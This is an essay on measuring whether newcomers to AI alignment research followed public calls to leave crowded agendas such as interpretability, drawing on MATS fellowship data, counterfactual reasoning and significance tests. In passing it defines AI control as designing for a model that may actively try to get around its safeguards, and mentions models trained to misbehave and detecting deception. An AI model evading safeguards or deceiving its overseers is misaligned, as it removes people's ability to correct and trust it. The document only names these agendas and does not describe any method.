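# Measuring whether newcomers heeded calls to leave crowded alignment agendas

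## What it would mean for newcomers to heed a call

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It is part of AI safety, a field that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, including both technical and non-technical work. Some senior researchers have complained in public that too many newcomers choose the same few lines of work, above all interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A call is a public text or interview that urges people to work on something other than a named line of research. Whether newcomers have heeded a call depends on what counts as acting on it and on what they would have done if nobody had published it.

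### Agendas and crowding

An agenda is a line of alignment research whose practitioners share methods or aims. Interpretability is one, and its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Scalable oversight is another, and *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes its aim as keeping a system aligned when people cannot directly evaluate what it does. Researchers in AI control assume that a system may be actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they design ways to get useful work from it anyway. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of a yearly survey, covers the field agenda by agenda. For each, it gives the argument for how the work would reduce risk, some of the people involved, the standing criticisms and recent papers. Its staff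 estimates are rough, such as 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model.

The borders between agendas are a matter of judgement. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he counts probes as interpretability and expects some listeners to disagree. (A probe is a simple statistical test for whether a given concept is present in a model's internal activity.) Anyone who counts the people in an agenda has to define what belongs to it first, and then use the same definition every year.

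A critic who calls an agenda crowded thinks it has more people than its marginal value justifies. Marginal value is what one more person would add, which can differ a good deal from the average for people already there. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of an area where 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value and the next person would produce 5. A newcomer deciding whether to join should go by the 5. If the newcomer would produce 7 units in another area, they would do more good there, whatever the two averages are.

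The value of an extra person usually falls because early arrivals take the best problems. Donny Feng, in an essay on neglected causes, separates this from a second consideration, that somebody else in a popular area would probably have done the newcomer's work anyway. Neither follows from an agenda's size alone. A large agenda may have plenty of good problems left, and an extra person in a very small one may make everybody else's work more valuable. Anyone can try to count the people working on an agenda, but calling it crowded also requires a judgement about how much value another person would add.

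Critics also suggest reasons why agendas become crowded. Nanda expects interpretability to attract more interest than it deserves because the puzzle is appealing, the teaching materials are better than in newer areas, and beginners can start with little computing power. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay critical of most current work, attributes crowding to selection. It argues that researchers who pick tractable problems get visible results, so they continue and keep getting funded, while those who pick hard problems stall and leave.

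### How newcomers enter the field

A newcomer is someone choosing a first or second alignment project. Newcomers can be at different career stages; Nanda has met undergraduates, professors and mid-career software engineers trying to enter the field through fellowships. In data, newcomers usually appear as first-time fellowship applicants or first-time authors.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes the usual route. It begins with five- or six-day courses from BlueDot, a training organisation. The next step is ARENA, a month of coding exercises that can be done in a group or alone. Part-time online fellowships follow, in which a small team works under a mentor for about three months. SPAR, the largest, accepted roughly 20% of people who applied to three to five projects in autumn 2025. Full-time paid fellowships are much harder to enter. MATS,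 which matches fellows with mentors, took about 5% of applicants for summer 2026, and Anthropic took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. Some people live on transition grants from BlueDot or the funder Coefficient Giving while they retrain. The median time to reach a full-time research job is a year or more.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) describes fellowships as the apparent default way for researchers to enter the field, with 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish one in 2026. That is about twice the 2025 estimate of the entire field's staff. The figures come from different sources and many fellows will not stay, but a cohort of that size could change what the field works on within a few years.

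The route also shapes newcomers' choices before they hear any call. ARENA teaches mechanistic interpretability alongside the basics of deep learning, and many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know the material, so a newcomer may well have practised interpretability before trying any other agenda. People often do several part-time fellowships in a row, so they face the choice of agenda again at each stage.

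Other people's decisions also limit a newcomer's choice of agenda. MATS's *Summer 2025* programme page says that applicants first pick a track (a broad area such as empirical research or policy) and then apply to streams, each run by one or more mentors around a research agenda. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the programme's largest. The number of places in each stream depends on which mentors take part and how many fellows they can supervise, whatever applicants prefer.

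### Four things that "heeding" can mean

A call to leave a crowded agenda can have four separate outcomes, and each can occur without the next. A newcomer may read the call. They may come to prefer a different agenda and state that preference on an application form or in a survey. They may take up a different project. Finally, the crowded agenda may come to make up a smaller part of the whole field.

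A call can persuade newcomers without changing which agenda they prefer. Nanda thinks that people are less interchangeable between agendas than talk of neglected areas suggests, and he directs only those who are "kind of indifferent" towards a less popular one. Someone strongly inclined towards interpretability could agree with the whole interview and still choose to work on it. If most newcomers had such a strong inclination, a call could convince everyone who read it and move very few of them.

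Newcomers can change their preferences without changing their projects. MATS lets applicants flag streams that interest them at the first stage, and later records which streams they apply to. The lists differ, and MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, covers applications to streams that the applicant had not flagged. Selection can also keep newcomers from the projects they prefer. A newcomer may rank control first and interpretability second, but receive an offer only from the interpretability stream. Nanda would not count that as a failure. He wants people to apply widely, and says he would be sad if someone slightly below the bar for control but solid for interpretability tried only control.

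Newcomers can change projects without changing the composition of the field. Suppose an interpretability stream and a control stream each have five places and many more applicants. One person who would have joined the interpretability stream joins the control stream instead. The next applicant in line takes the empty interpretability place, and somebody else loses the control place. Two or more people now have different projects, but each stream still has five fellows. The composition changes only if the number of places changes, or if places would otherwise have stayed empty. Nanda makes a similar point about whole agendas, whose growth depends on hiring and mentoring capacity as well as on how many people want to join.

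The later outcomes can also occur without the earlier ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an imaginary newcomer, Alice, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it internally knows), realises she is making no headway, and moves to technical governance. No call influences her decision. Across the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier survey, says in its introduction that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years.

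Nanda encourages some people to take up something other than interpretability, and he mentions Cody Rushing as an example. Rushing, whom Nanda supervised at MATS, now works full-time on control at Redwood Research. A newcomer's project did change in this case, but the advice Nanda describes was private conversation, which is not a call, and one person's move is too small to detect in the field's composition.

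### Counts and shares

An indicator is a countable trace of what people work on, such as applications, papers or forum posts. A researcher can use any indicator to measure an agenda's count or its share, which is that count divided by the count for all agendas in the same source and period. An agenda's count can rise while its share falls, or fall while its share rises.

Suppose an agenda grows from 100 people to 150 while the whole field grows from 400 to 900. Someone could cite the 50% rise in the agenda's headcount to show that newcomers ignored a call, or the fall in its share of the field from 25% to 17% to show that they followed it. The agenda's share of new arrivals more closely reflects what newcomers did. If nobody left or switched, that share is 10%, because 50 of the field's 500 new people joined the agenda. The agenda's share of the whole field changes more slowly because it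 also counts everyone who joined earlier.

Whether an agenda's headcount or its share of the field matters more depends on the critic's claim. If the critic says the agenda has run short of good problems or mentors, headcount matters, and 150 people are more crowded than 100 however fast other agendas grow. The share matters if the critic says the field divides its people badly. Nanda says the "current fraction is too high" for the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models fully, but he also wants more talented people in every area of AI safety, including interpretability. A rising headcount with a falling share would be what he asked for. A critic who thinks the agenda is worthless would still object that 50 more people were wasting their time.

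In a growing field, counts mislead more often than shares do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits an annual growth rate of 21% to technical staff. At that rate, an agenda that keeps its share doubles in under four years, whether or not anyone has called on newcomers to leave it. Shares, however, depend on what goes into the total. An agenda of 100 people would make up 17% of the roughly 600 technical workers estimated for 2025, and 9% of the 1,100 in the field as a whole. A burst of hiring in policy would lower the 9% figure even if no researcher changed topic.

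### What would have happened without the call

Suppose that the invented agenda's fall from 25% to 17% took place in the two years after a prominent call. The fall does not yet show that the call had any effect. For that one needs the counterfactual, which is what newcomers would have done had nobody published the call. The change over time then splits into two parts:

(share after − share before) = (share after − counterfactual share) + (counterfactual share − share before)

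The first part on the right is the effect of the call, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. A before-and-after comparison gives only their sum, here a fall of 8 percentage points. If the share would have fallen to 17% without the call, the call had no effect. If it would have risen to 30%, the call lowered it by 13 points. If it would have fallen to 12%, the call raised it by 5 points, the opposite of what its author wanted. The last case could happen if the person making the call also encourages people to join the field. Nanda calls interpretability oversubscribed in an interview recorded in July 2025, according to host Rob Wiblin's episode page, but in the same interview he explains how to get started in interpretability and invites applications to work with him at MATS.

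Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. One guide is the prior trend, which is how the indicator was already changing before the call. If the agenda's share had been dropping by 4 points a year, a further drop of 8 points over the next two years would match the trend, and none of it would be attributed to the call.

A harder problem is a confound, another cause that moves the indicator at about the same time as the call. Arb Research's survey includes a 2025 report in which Nanda's team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, then a very popular interpretability technique, and said it would give them lower priority. A newcomer who read that report might have dropped interpretability without hearing the interview. Nanda draws on the same line of work in the interview, so the call and a shift away from interpretability could appear together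 even if the interview persuaded nobody.

Outcomes can differ greatly from effects. According to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, 123 of the 342 alumni of BlueDot's 2022 course went on to work full-time on AI safety, but only 20 of them would not have done so without the course. On those figures, crediting the course with all 123 careers would overstate its effect about sixfold. Even the figure of 20 calls for caution if it rests on alumni's self-reports. MATS warns that such answers in its own alumni survey are a subjective view and "not a controlled estimate".

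Whether newcomers followed a call doesn't show whether the call was right, since they might leave an agenda in large numbers on bad advice or stay despite good advice. Nanda tells listeners not to assume that he is correct, and allows that the ambitious interpretability he now doubts may yet succeed. *The Field of AI Alignment* likewise concedes that the easy problems could, under its own account of selection, turn out to be the right ones. Applications and papers can help establish whether newcomers left, but whether the next person would have done more good elsewhere depends on the value of research that may take years to judge.

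## Choosing the calls to test and writing down what each predicts

To test a call, a researcher needs a dated text with a known audience and a request whose results can be counted. The researcher has to record the same facts about every text: when it came out, who wrote it, whom the author addresses, which agenda those people should leave, which they should join, and how widely the text was read. A text that only describes crowding doesn't qualify because it contains no request.

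### Four calls from 2023 to 2025

The most direct call is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches classes on AI safety. He posted it on 17 August 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site where many alignment researchers publish. He argues that almost anything people hope to do with interpretability is probably easier without it, and that current tools are far from able to detect deception, the usual motive for the work. In one section, he argues that too many junior researchers choose interpretability. He reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. He also admits that he steered too many of his own students toward it.

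Segerie lists alternatives, including technical work for AI governance, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and public outreach. He exempts anyone with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability and wants a "non-zero" number of researchers to stay.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, is harder to code. He objects to "streetlighting", his word for choosing problems because they are easy, but names no single agenda to leave. He also tells the researchers he is criticising that they "are not the intended audience". He wants to recruit different people, who would form a community mostly separate from the present field. He says university effective altruism clubs mostly supply ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, while the hard problems need roughly the technical skill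 of a physics postdoc.

The essay barely meets the definition of a call, and a researcher should not code it as a call to leave interpretability. In a reply in the comments that appears to be his, Wentworth distinguishes interpretability from the work he is attacking. He thinks most interpretability research is bad, but says that with about ten times more time the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

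Nanda recorded his interview with 80,000 Hours on 17 and 21 July 2025, but nobody could act on it until it was published, sometime between then and the 12 September fellowship deadline advertised on Wiblin's episode page. The phrase "probably too popular relative to other alignment research" is a heading in that page's written summary, followed by another saying that the field still needs people. In the interview itself, Nanda says that one should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He mentions control and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them) as promising newer areas, and worries that scalable oversight and adversarial robustness get too little discussion.

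Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Its companion piece has the same date, and Nanda said in a talk about the two posts, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had published both the day before the talk. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. It asks other interpretability researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose an objective task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

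The team also responds to the objection that ambitious reverse-engineering may not be overcrowded, saying "we find it pretty hard to tell". They believe that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, but are unsure how much of that is ambitious reverse-engineering in practice. Their core claim is that "more pragmatism would be great", and they say they are not asking for reverse-engineering to stop.

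| Call | Date | People addressed | What to leave | What to take up | Signs of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie | 17 August 2023 | Alignment researchers, with a section on juniors | Interpretability | Technical governance, capability benchmarks, adversarial training, outreach | 92 comments; Alignment Forum karma of 96; a public debate; a later rebuttal |
| *The Field of AI Alignment* | December 2024 | People who could recruit from outside the field, and their recruits | Easy problems in any agenda | The core hard problems, in a separate community | Long comment thread |
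| 80,000 Hours interview | Recorded July 2025, out by 12 September | Listeners considering a career in interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability, for those with no strong preference | A more neglected agenda, such as control | Video, podcast and transcript |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | 1 December 2025 | Working interpretability researchers | Ambitious reverse-engineering as the default | Interpretability tied to objective tasks | 13 linking posts in eight weeks; a talk the next day |

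Karma, comments and links are weak evidence of whether a call reached newcomers. Karma is the net score from readers' votes, and people who vote or comment on a research forum have usually been reading it for a while. Of the 13 posts that link to DeepMind's post, two are duplicates, one is the team's own companion piece, and only one, a self-study journal, looks like a beginner's. A newcomer may also hear about a call from a mentor or a course, which leaves no trace online.

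Publication dates are imprecise too, because people keep finding an essay for years. Segerie debated his essay with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, on 23 September 2023, and *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* is the transcript. LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's larger sister site, later included the essay in its best of 2023. Another post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, recommends reading Segerie's essay before arguing against its conclusion. Any of these could have introduced the call to people who were not yet in the field in August 2023.

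### Candidates from 2026

The nearest equivalents from 2026 are poorly suited to testing interpretability's share. In *PSA*, posted on 12 June, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) point out that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They add that they are "not necessarily saying this is bad" and that neither of them works on alignment. They later changed the title because they thought the original was needlessly provocative. The post is not a call, because they ask nobody to move. A reply to *PSA* categorises the same field differently. It includes mechanistic interpretability in "direct alignment work" and puts the number of people doing such work at a few hundred.

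*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, last edited in March 2026, does ask people working on "post-alignment problems" not to assume that direct research is the answer. These are the problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intended. Alternatives to direct research include pausing frontier development or first building assistant AI to help with the problems. Anyone could test this call the same way as the others, but with counts for a different agenda.

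Other writing pulls newcomers back towards interpretability. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the DeepMind approach because a useful tool may not provide any understanding of the model. In *The Field at a Glance* (14 April 2026), someone trying to enter the field credits Nanda's writing as a main influence but describes mechanistic interpretability as "crucial and neglected". One reader can't show how others respond, but a researcher who took this person's exposure to Nanda as evidence that they heeded the call to leave would have the result backwards.

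### What each call predicts

If newcomers followed Segerie, interpretability's share of first projects should fall and the shares of the alternatives he named should rise. He is "a bit less confident" that interpretability is over-represented among senior researchers, so the fall should be larger among newcomers. An equal fall in both groups would suggest a cause that affects everyone, such as disappointing results.

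His ARENA figure is a bad baseline, partly because sixteen projects are too few. A fall from 14 of 16 to 11 of 16 the next year could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.39 under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). The count would have to drop to 7 before the difference passed the usual 5% threshold. Critics also tend to quote striking numbers, and an unusually high figure is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nobody reads the essay.

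Nanda's interview predicts a much smaller change, because he encourages only people without a strong preference to work on something else. Suppose that 40 of every 100 newcomers would choose interpretability, a quarter of those 40 have no strong preference, half of that quarter hear the interview, and half of those who hear it act on it. Then 2.5 people switch, and interpretability's share falls from 40% to 37.5%. These proportions are invented, but even generous ones give an effect that would be hard to detect in a survey of a few hundred people.

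If newcomers heeded DeepMind's post, the change would appear within interpretability research. More papers would test their methods on an objective task against simple alternatives, and fewer would rely only on how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal activity, a measure the team regrets spending much of 2024 on. Interpretability's share could stay the same. It could also fall if pragmatic projects were no longer labelled interpretability, but that wouldn't mean newcomers had left the agenda.

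Wentworth's essay makes no clear prediction about interpretability's share. If people acted on it, more entrants would have advanced training in physics or a comparable field, and more would work outside the usual programmes. One commenter, a physics PhD student, wants to contribute but has no lead except applying to MATS, which "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research". If this student applied anyway, fellowship data would show them as an ordinary applicant. Segerie, who also commented, recognises the failure he had described in interpretability but is "highly skeptical" that recruiting physicists would help.

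A fall in interpretability's share would therefore fit Segerie's call well and Nanda's interview weakly. It would say little about the other two.

### How long each trace takes to appear

A newcomer who changes their mind today will show up in forum posts first and in other data later. Apart from the team's own companion piece, which came out the same day, posts linking to DeepMind's post appeared between three days and about eight weeks after it. Most of those writers already had something to say. A newcomer's first post might take a month, since Nanda advises beginners to learn through small projects of about two weeks.

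Fellowship schedules affect how soon newcomers can respond to a call. Applications to work with Nanda in the January 2026 cohort closed on 12 September 2025, at most 53 days after he finished recording the interview. Accepted fellows then waited about four months to start. He says his supervision is often enough to get newcomers "producing top conference papers in three or four months", which suggests a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) in April or May. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, meets in December. Adding these intervals gives the shortest delays a researcher should expect.

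| Trace | Delay after reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 3 days to 8 weeks | Dates of posts linking to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, without its companion piece |
| Fellowship application | Up to 2 months when a round is open, longer otherwise | The September deadline on Wiblin's episode page |
| Fellowship project | About 4 months | From that deadline to the January cohort |
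| Preprint | 7 to 8 months | Adds the three or four months of supervised work that Nanda describes to 80,000 Hours |
| Conference paper | About 15 months | Assumes that a paper finished in April or May 2026 appears at NeurIPS that December |

The last three rows assume a person who reads the call just before a deadline, gets in on the first attempt and works with an unusually productive supervisor. Anyone who takes a course first, misses a round or has a paper rejected will take longer. The delays are best used to decide when a window opens, and the window should stay open for about a year. Working researchers, the audience for DeepMind's post, can skip the application stage and change method at their next project.

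On this timetable, the first conference papers by people who heeded Segerie in August 2023 would have appeared in about November 2024, a month before Wentworth's essay. The two later calls are even harder to separate. Nanda's team published its post less than five months after the last recording day of his interview, and both express his views. A researcher can't separate the two using paper counts, and so should treat them as a single event in that data. Applications might separate them, since Nanda's January round had closed before the December post came out.

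It is also too early to see some results. A newcomer who read the December post and joined MATS's summer 2026 cohort would post a first preprint around September or October 2026, and most of that cohort's conference papers would follow in 2027. Flat numbers before then would not show that newcomers ignored the post.

### Why the test should come before the data

Four calls, five kinds of trace and two reasonable definitions of interpretability make 40 possible tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would look like successes even if no newcomer had heeded a call. A researcher who can also move the start of the window by a few months has many more chances of a false positive. Someone who finds no change after seven months may sincerely decide that twelve is more realistic, but would probably not have reconsidered if the first result had been positive.

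The categories are equally open to interpretation. Segerie recommends monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as an easier alternative to studying its internals. The DeepMind team classes reading the chain of thought as "black box interpretability", so whether a newcomer who took Segerie's advice left interpretability depends on how broadly the field is defined. Glitch tokens, odd strings of text that make a model misbehave, raise the same problem. Segerie discusses them among the possible benefits of interpretability, while *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a published taxonomy of agendas, puts them under "model psychopathology".

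That taxonomy gives a short definition and a count of papers for each agenda, so a researcher could adopt its boundaries. They will not suit every call. Before counting, the researcher should choose one main definition and name any second definition used as a check.

A usable prediction for Segerie's essay might be that, among first-time authors of alignment preprints posted from March 2024 to February 2025, interpretability's share will be at least five percentage points below the level implied by its prior trend. It would also include a smaller gap among experienced authors. The window opens seven months after the essay's publication. The baseline is the trend because Segerie may have been responding to a change already under way. The five-point threshold is a judgement about what would be worth noticing, and another researcher might choose three. But once the threshold is written down,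 a gap of two points counts as a failed prediction.

Anyone who follows the field already knows some of what happened after a call made in 2023, and that knowledge could shape their predictions. To guard against this partly, one person can write the prediction and the category rules, and others can sort the papers without seeing their dates, so they can't tell whether a paper came before or after the call. The DeepMind post allows a cleaner test because most of the conference papers its newcomer readers might write don't exist yet, and a prediction about them published now could not have been fitted to the results.

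## Fellowship data: separating what applicants want from what is offered

Fellowship records can show a change in newcomers' choices months before papers do. Applications show which places people wanted, and are easy to confuse with the list of fellows and projects, which shows how many places each agenda had. Whether newcomers heeded a call depends on what they wanted, but MATS's older figures on agendas mostly describe its fellows rather than its applicants.

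### Who decides what fellows work on

MATS settles most of its mix of agendas before it picks any fellows. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes this process for one cohort. Researchers who wanted to mentor filled in a form, and the programme's executive chose 15 mentors. Because money was short, the executive also limited how many fellows each mentor could have, based on how much it thought one more fellow would add. Then 461 people applied for about 60 places. Applicants changed the mix only slightly, when one mentor found no application good enough and took nobody.

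Most fellows did not fully choose their projects either. In a survey of that cohort, about a quarter said they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter picked from a list or took an assigned project, and the rest were in between. A fellow in an interpretability stream may be working on a project the mentor had ready.

MATS has since become much more selective about mentors. It turned down only about two would-be mentors for summer 2023, but accepted 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd compares the programme to an index fund because it backs many approaches. Such a programme could keep filling its interpretability places for years after most applicants had lost interest in them.

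In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows, 52% of presentations featured interpretability research. A reader who works in AI policy argued in response to MATS's report on the cohort that fellows' research interests depend on how the programme selects mentors and fellows. The reader cited ERA, another fellowship, which planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance.

The reader was right that 52% does not measure what newcomers wanted. MATS had separately collected the research interests of 1,331 people applying for one of the next two cohorts, and interpretability was the most popular, as it was among 54 potential mentors. Applicants therefore did want interpretability places, but the number offered could have been well above or below what they would have chosen.

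### Shares before and after Segerie's essay

MATS reported agenda shares for one cohort before Segerie's August 2023 essay and one after it, and a target for a third cohort. The summer 2023 fellows began their research in July, so the essay could not have affected which stream they joined.

| Cohort | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | About 20% |
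| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research on interpretability | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned share of fellows' research on interpretability | 35% |

We can't safely conclude from these shares whether newcomers followed Segerie's advice, because the mentors changed too. Only six mentors took part in both of the first two cohorts, and the other 17 winter mentors brought their own agendas. Mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled between the first two rows, which could make it look as if newcomers did the opposite of what he asked, while comparing 52% with 35% could make it look as if they followed his advice.

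MATS itself planned the later fall. It judged that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented and announced that it would give a larger proportion of its research to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. The summer 2024 cohort then grew to about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to MATS. Segerie's essay, or similar criticism, may have influenced the plan. If so, the call would have changed what newcomers worked on without any of them heeding it.

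The three figures for winter 2023–24 also vary with the definition used. A talk can feature interpretability and still belong mainly to another agenda, which may be why 52% is higher than 44%. Comparing the 52% with the summer target gives a fall of 17 percentage points, but the planned fall was 9 points when both figures use the same definition.

One large stream can also change interpretability's share. Nanda's stream had 10 of the 63 winter fellows. If the 44% of research on interpretability corresponds to about 28 fellows, the share without his stream would have been 18 of 53, or about a third. Whether he takes part in a cohort could therefore shift the share by around 10 points, twice the threshold suggested earlier for Segerie's essay.

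### Applications in summer 2026

Applications by agenda are available for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, called 10.0. They come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses meant to help design the next selection round. The analyses are hosted on pages.dev, a general hosting service, rather than on MATS's own site. Their tables are more reliable than the conclusions written beneath them. One conclusion describes a growing share of applicants with a bachelor's degree, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. Another describes control streams as strongly averse to mathematical skill, but the table gives that skill a small positive weight.

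After applicants chose a track, a language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and MATS scored the rest and kept the best. Those who remained could apply to streams. Each stream ranked the applicants it would consider taking, and the highest-ranked received offers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 people at the start, 804 at the stream stage, 189 ranked by at least one stream, and 126 with offers.

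MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 streams in the empirical track into groups. The three largest are interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm), and control and oversight. The last two columns of the table below show MATS's counts divided by the number of streams.

| Group | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People whom at least one ranked | Applicants per stream | Ranked per stream |
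|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 76 | 5.1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 64 | 5.5 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 48 | 4.5 |

The number of people ranked in each area mostly follows its number of streams. Interpretability had the fewest people ranked, 41, but its streams ranked about five people each, as the others did. If MATS had run 13 interpretability streams and 8 control streams, the two areas' totals would probably have been roughly swapped, even with the same applicants.

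The number of applicants per stream is a flawed measure of what people want, because MATS counts each person once in a group, however many of its streams they applied to. A group's count can never exceed the total number of applicants, so adding streams tends to lower the figure per stream, whatever people prefer. Interpretability had 76 applicants per stream and control had 48. This seems to support Nanda's view that interpretability is oversubscribed, and suggests that plenty of people still wanted to work on it about half a year after his interview came out, but the gap could partly reflect how many streams each group had.

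Of the 804 people who reached the stream stage, 75% applied to at least one interpretability stream, 87% to at least one evaluations stream and 78% to at least one control stream. The average applicant therefore appears in more than two of the three groups. Counting everyone who applied to an interpretability stream as wanting interpretability can barely separate those who preferred it from those who added it as a fallback.

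One way to see how little the measure reveals is to imagine applicants with no preferences at all. Suppose each of the 804 people picked five of the 34 streams at random. The chance of missing all eight interpretability streams would be

C(26,5) / C(34,5) ≈ 0.24

where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five streams from n. About 76% of people would then apply to at least one interpretability stream, or 77 people per stream. The same calculation gives 64 per stream for evaluations and 57 for control. The real figures were 76, 64 and 48. Completely indifferent applicants would produce the whole gap between interpretability and evaluations, and about 70% of the gap between interpretability and control.

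Five streams is a guess, picked because it fits the interpretability figure, and the number of applicants is also uncertain. In its analysis of how applicants and streams matched, MATS counts 1,059 people at the stream stage instead of 804. On that count, only 57% applied to an interpretability stream. If each of them had picked three streams at random, the figures per stream would be 75, 68 and 63. Control is below the random prediction in both versions, so applicants may really have been less interested in it. They may also have felt less qualified for it, and some people at this stage were mainly interested in policy or theory.

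### Applications and first choices

People apply to streams for reasons other than preference. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, an account by someone who won a place in the autumn 2026 cohort, describes applying to nine streams, which took 20 to 25 hours and about 4,500 words. One application, of around 1,000 words, went to a Meta stream whose work did not greatly excite the applicant. A count of applications per stream would give it the same weight as the application to the OpenAI stream that made the offer.

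The same applicant advises others to favour streams with several mentors, because one application then reaches more people. The applicant also suggests writing about a topic that few others will choose, and regretted writing one essay about natural language autoencoders because they were so popular at the time. Advice like this could move applications away from a crowded topic even if nobody thought it had too many researchers, because applicants would only be trying to stand out.

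First choices would be a better measure, and MATS collects them by letting people at the stream stage rank the streams they applied to. MATS compares these rankings with the streams joined by the 108 people who accepted offers. Of the 90 who had ranked the stream they joined, 40 had put it first, 21 second, 5 third and 24 fourth or lower, so more than half of the 90 had ranked another stream higher. A researcher who inferred these fellows' preferences from their projects would often be wrong, although some may have preferred another stream within the same agenda.

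Applicants could still rank streams strategically. If they believe that ranking a stream first improves their chances of getting in, some will rank a stream they have a good chance of getting into above one they like better. Whether that happened in summer 2026 depends on when applicants made their lists and who could see the lists.

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 people in the summer 2026 pool, or 26%, said they had applied before. They made up 35% of those who reached the stream stage on the empirical track and 46% of everyone a stream ranked. Someone MATS rejected a year earlier may still be a newcomer, but their choice of agenda could reflect advice they got after the rejection or a project they had already started. The figures by agenda do not separate returning applicants from first-time applicants.

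Those figures also exclude Nanda's applicants, because he runs a separate selection process. This probably leaves out some of the people most committed to interpretability. For winter 2023–24, he asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him what they had found, which few people would do for a fallback option.

### Breaks between cohorts

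A single cohort cannot show a change, even with perfect data on first choices. The 604 people who applied to interpretability streams in summer 2026 could be a record high or a drop from an earlier peak. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers five cohorts, but it reports only the pool's size and background and does not break it down by agenda.

| Cohort | Completed applications |
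|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 1,296 |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

The applicant pool grew by 71% between the last two cohorts. MATS had begun sponsoring The Cognitive Revolution to advertise the summer 2026 programme to people who build AI products. If such advertising brought in many software engineers with no background in alignment, the mix of preferences could change even if nobody had changed their mind. Conversely, a call might persuade existing applicants to leave interpretability while new applicants who had never heard it took their place, leaving the mix unchanged.

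The table of applicants' education has a break at the same point. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, then dropped to 8% in summer 2026. The four education categories add up to only 75% in that cohort, down from at least 98% in earlier ones. Missing answers or a changed form could explain much of the drop in doctorates, so the drop is weak evidence that people with doctorates lost interest. For the same reason, adjusting for education would not make the last cohort comparable with the earlier ones.

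Selection also changed. Streams used to review their own applicants, but MATS says it partly centralized review for the winter 2026 cohort and fully centralized it for the first time in summer 2026. Most summer 2026 applicants had left the process before they could apply to a stream, so any count of stream applications from that cohort covers people with high scores, whereas a count from an older cohort could include almost anyone who was interested.

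MATS's scoring may have removed some of the people who heeded a call. On the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60 depending on how closely a person's experience matched the streams they were applying to. Someone who had practised interpretability but applied to control after reading Nanda's interview would lose 40% of their research-skills score if MATS judged their experience to be distant from control, while a similar person who stayed with interpretability would lose nothing. Nobody has shown how often this happened, but it would make the stream-stage figures understate any movement between agendas.

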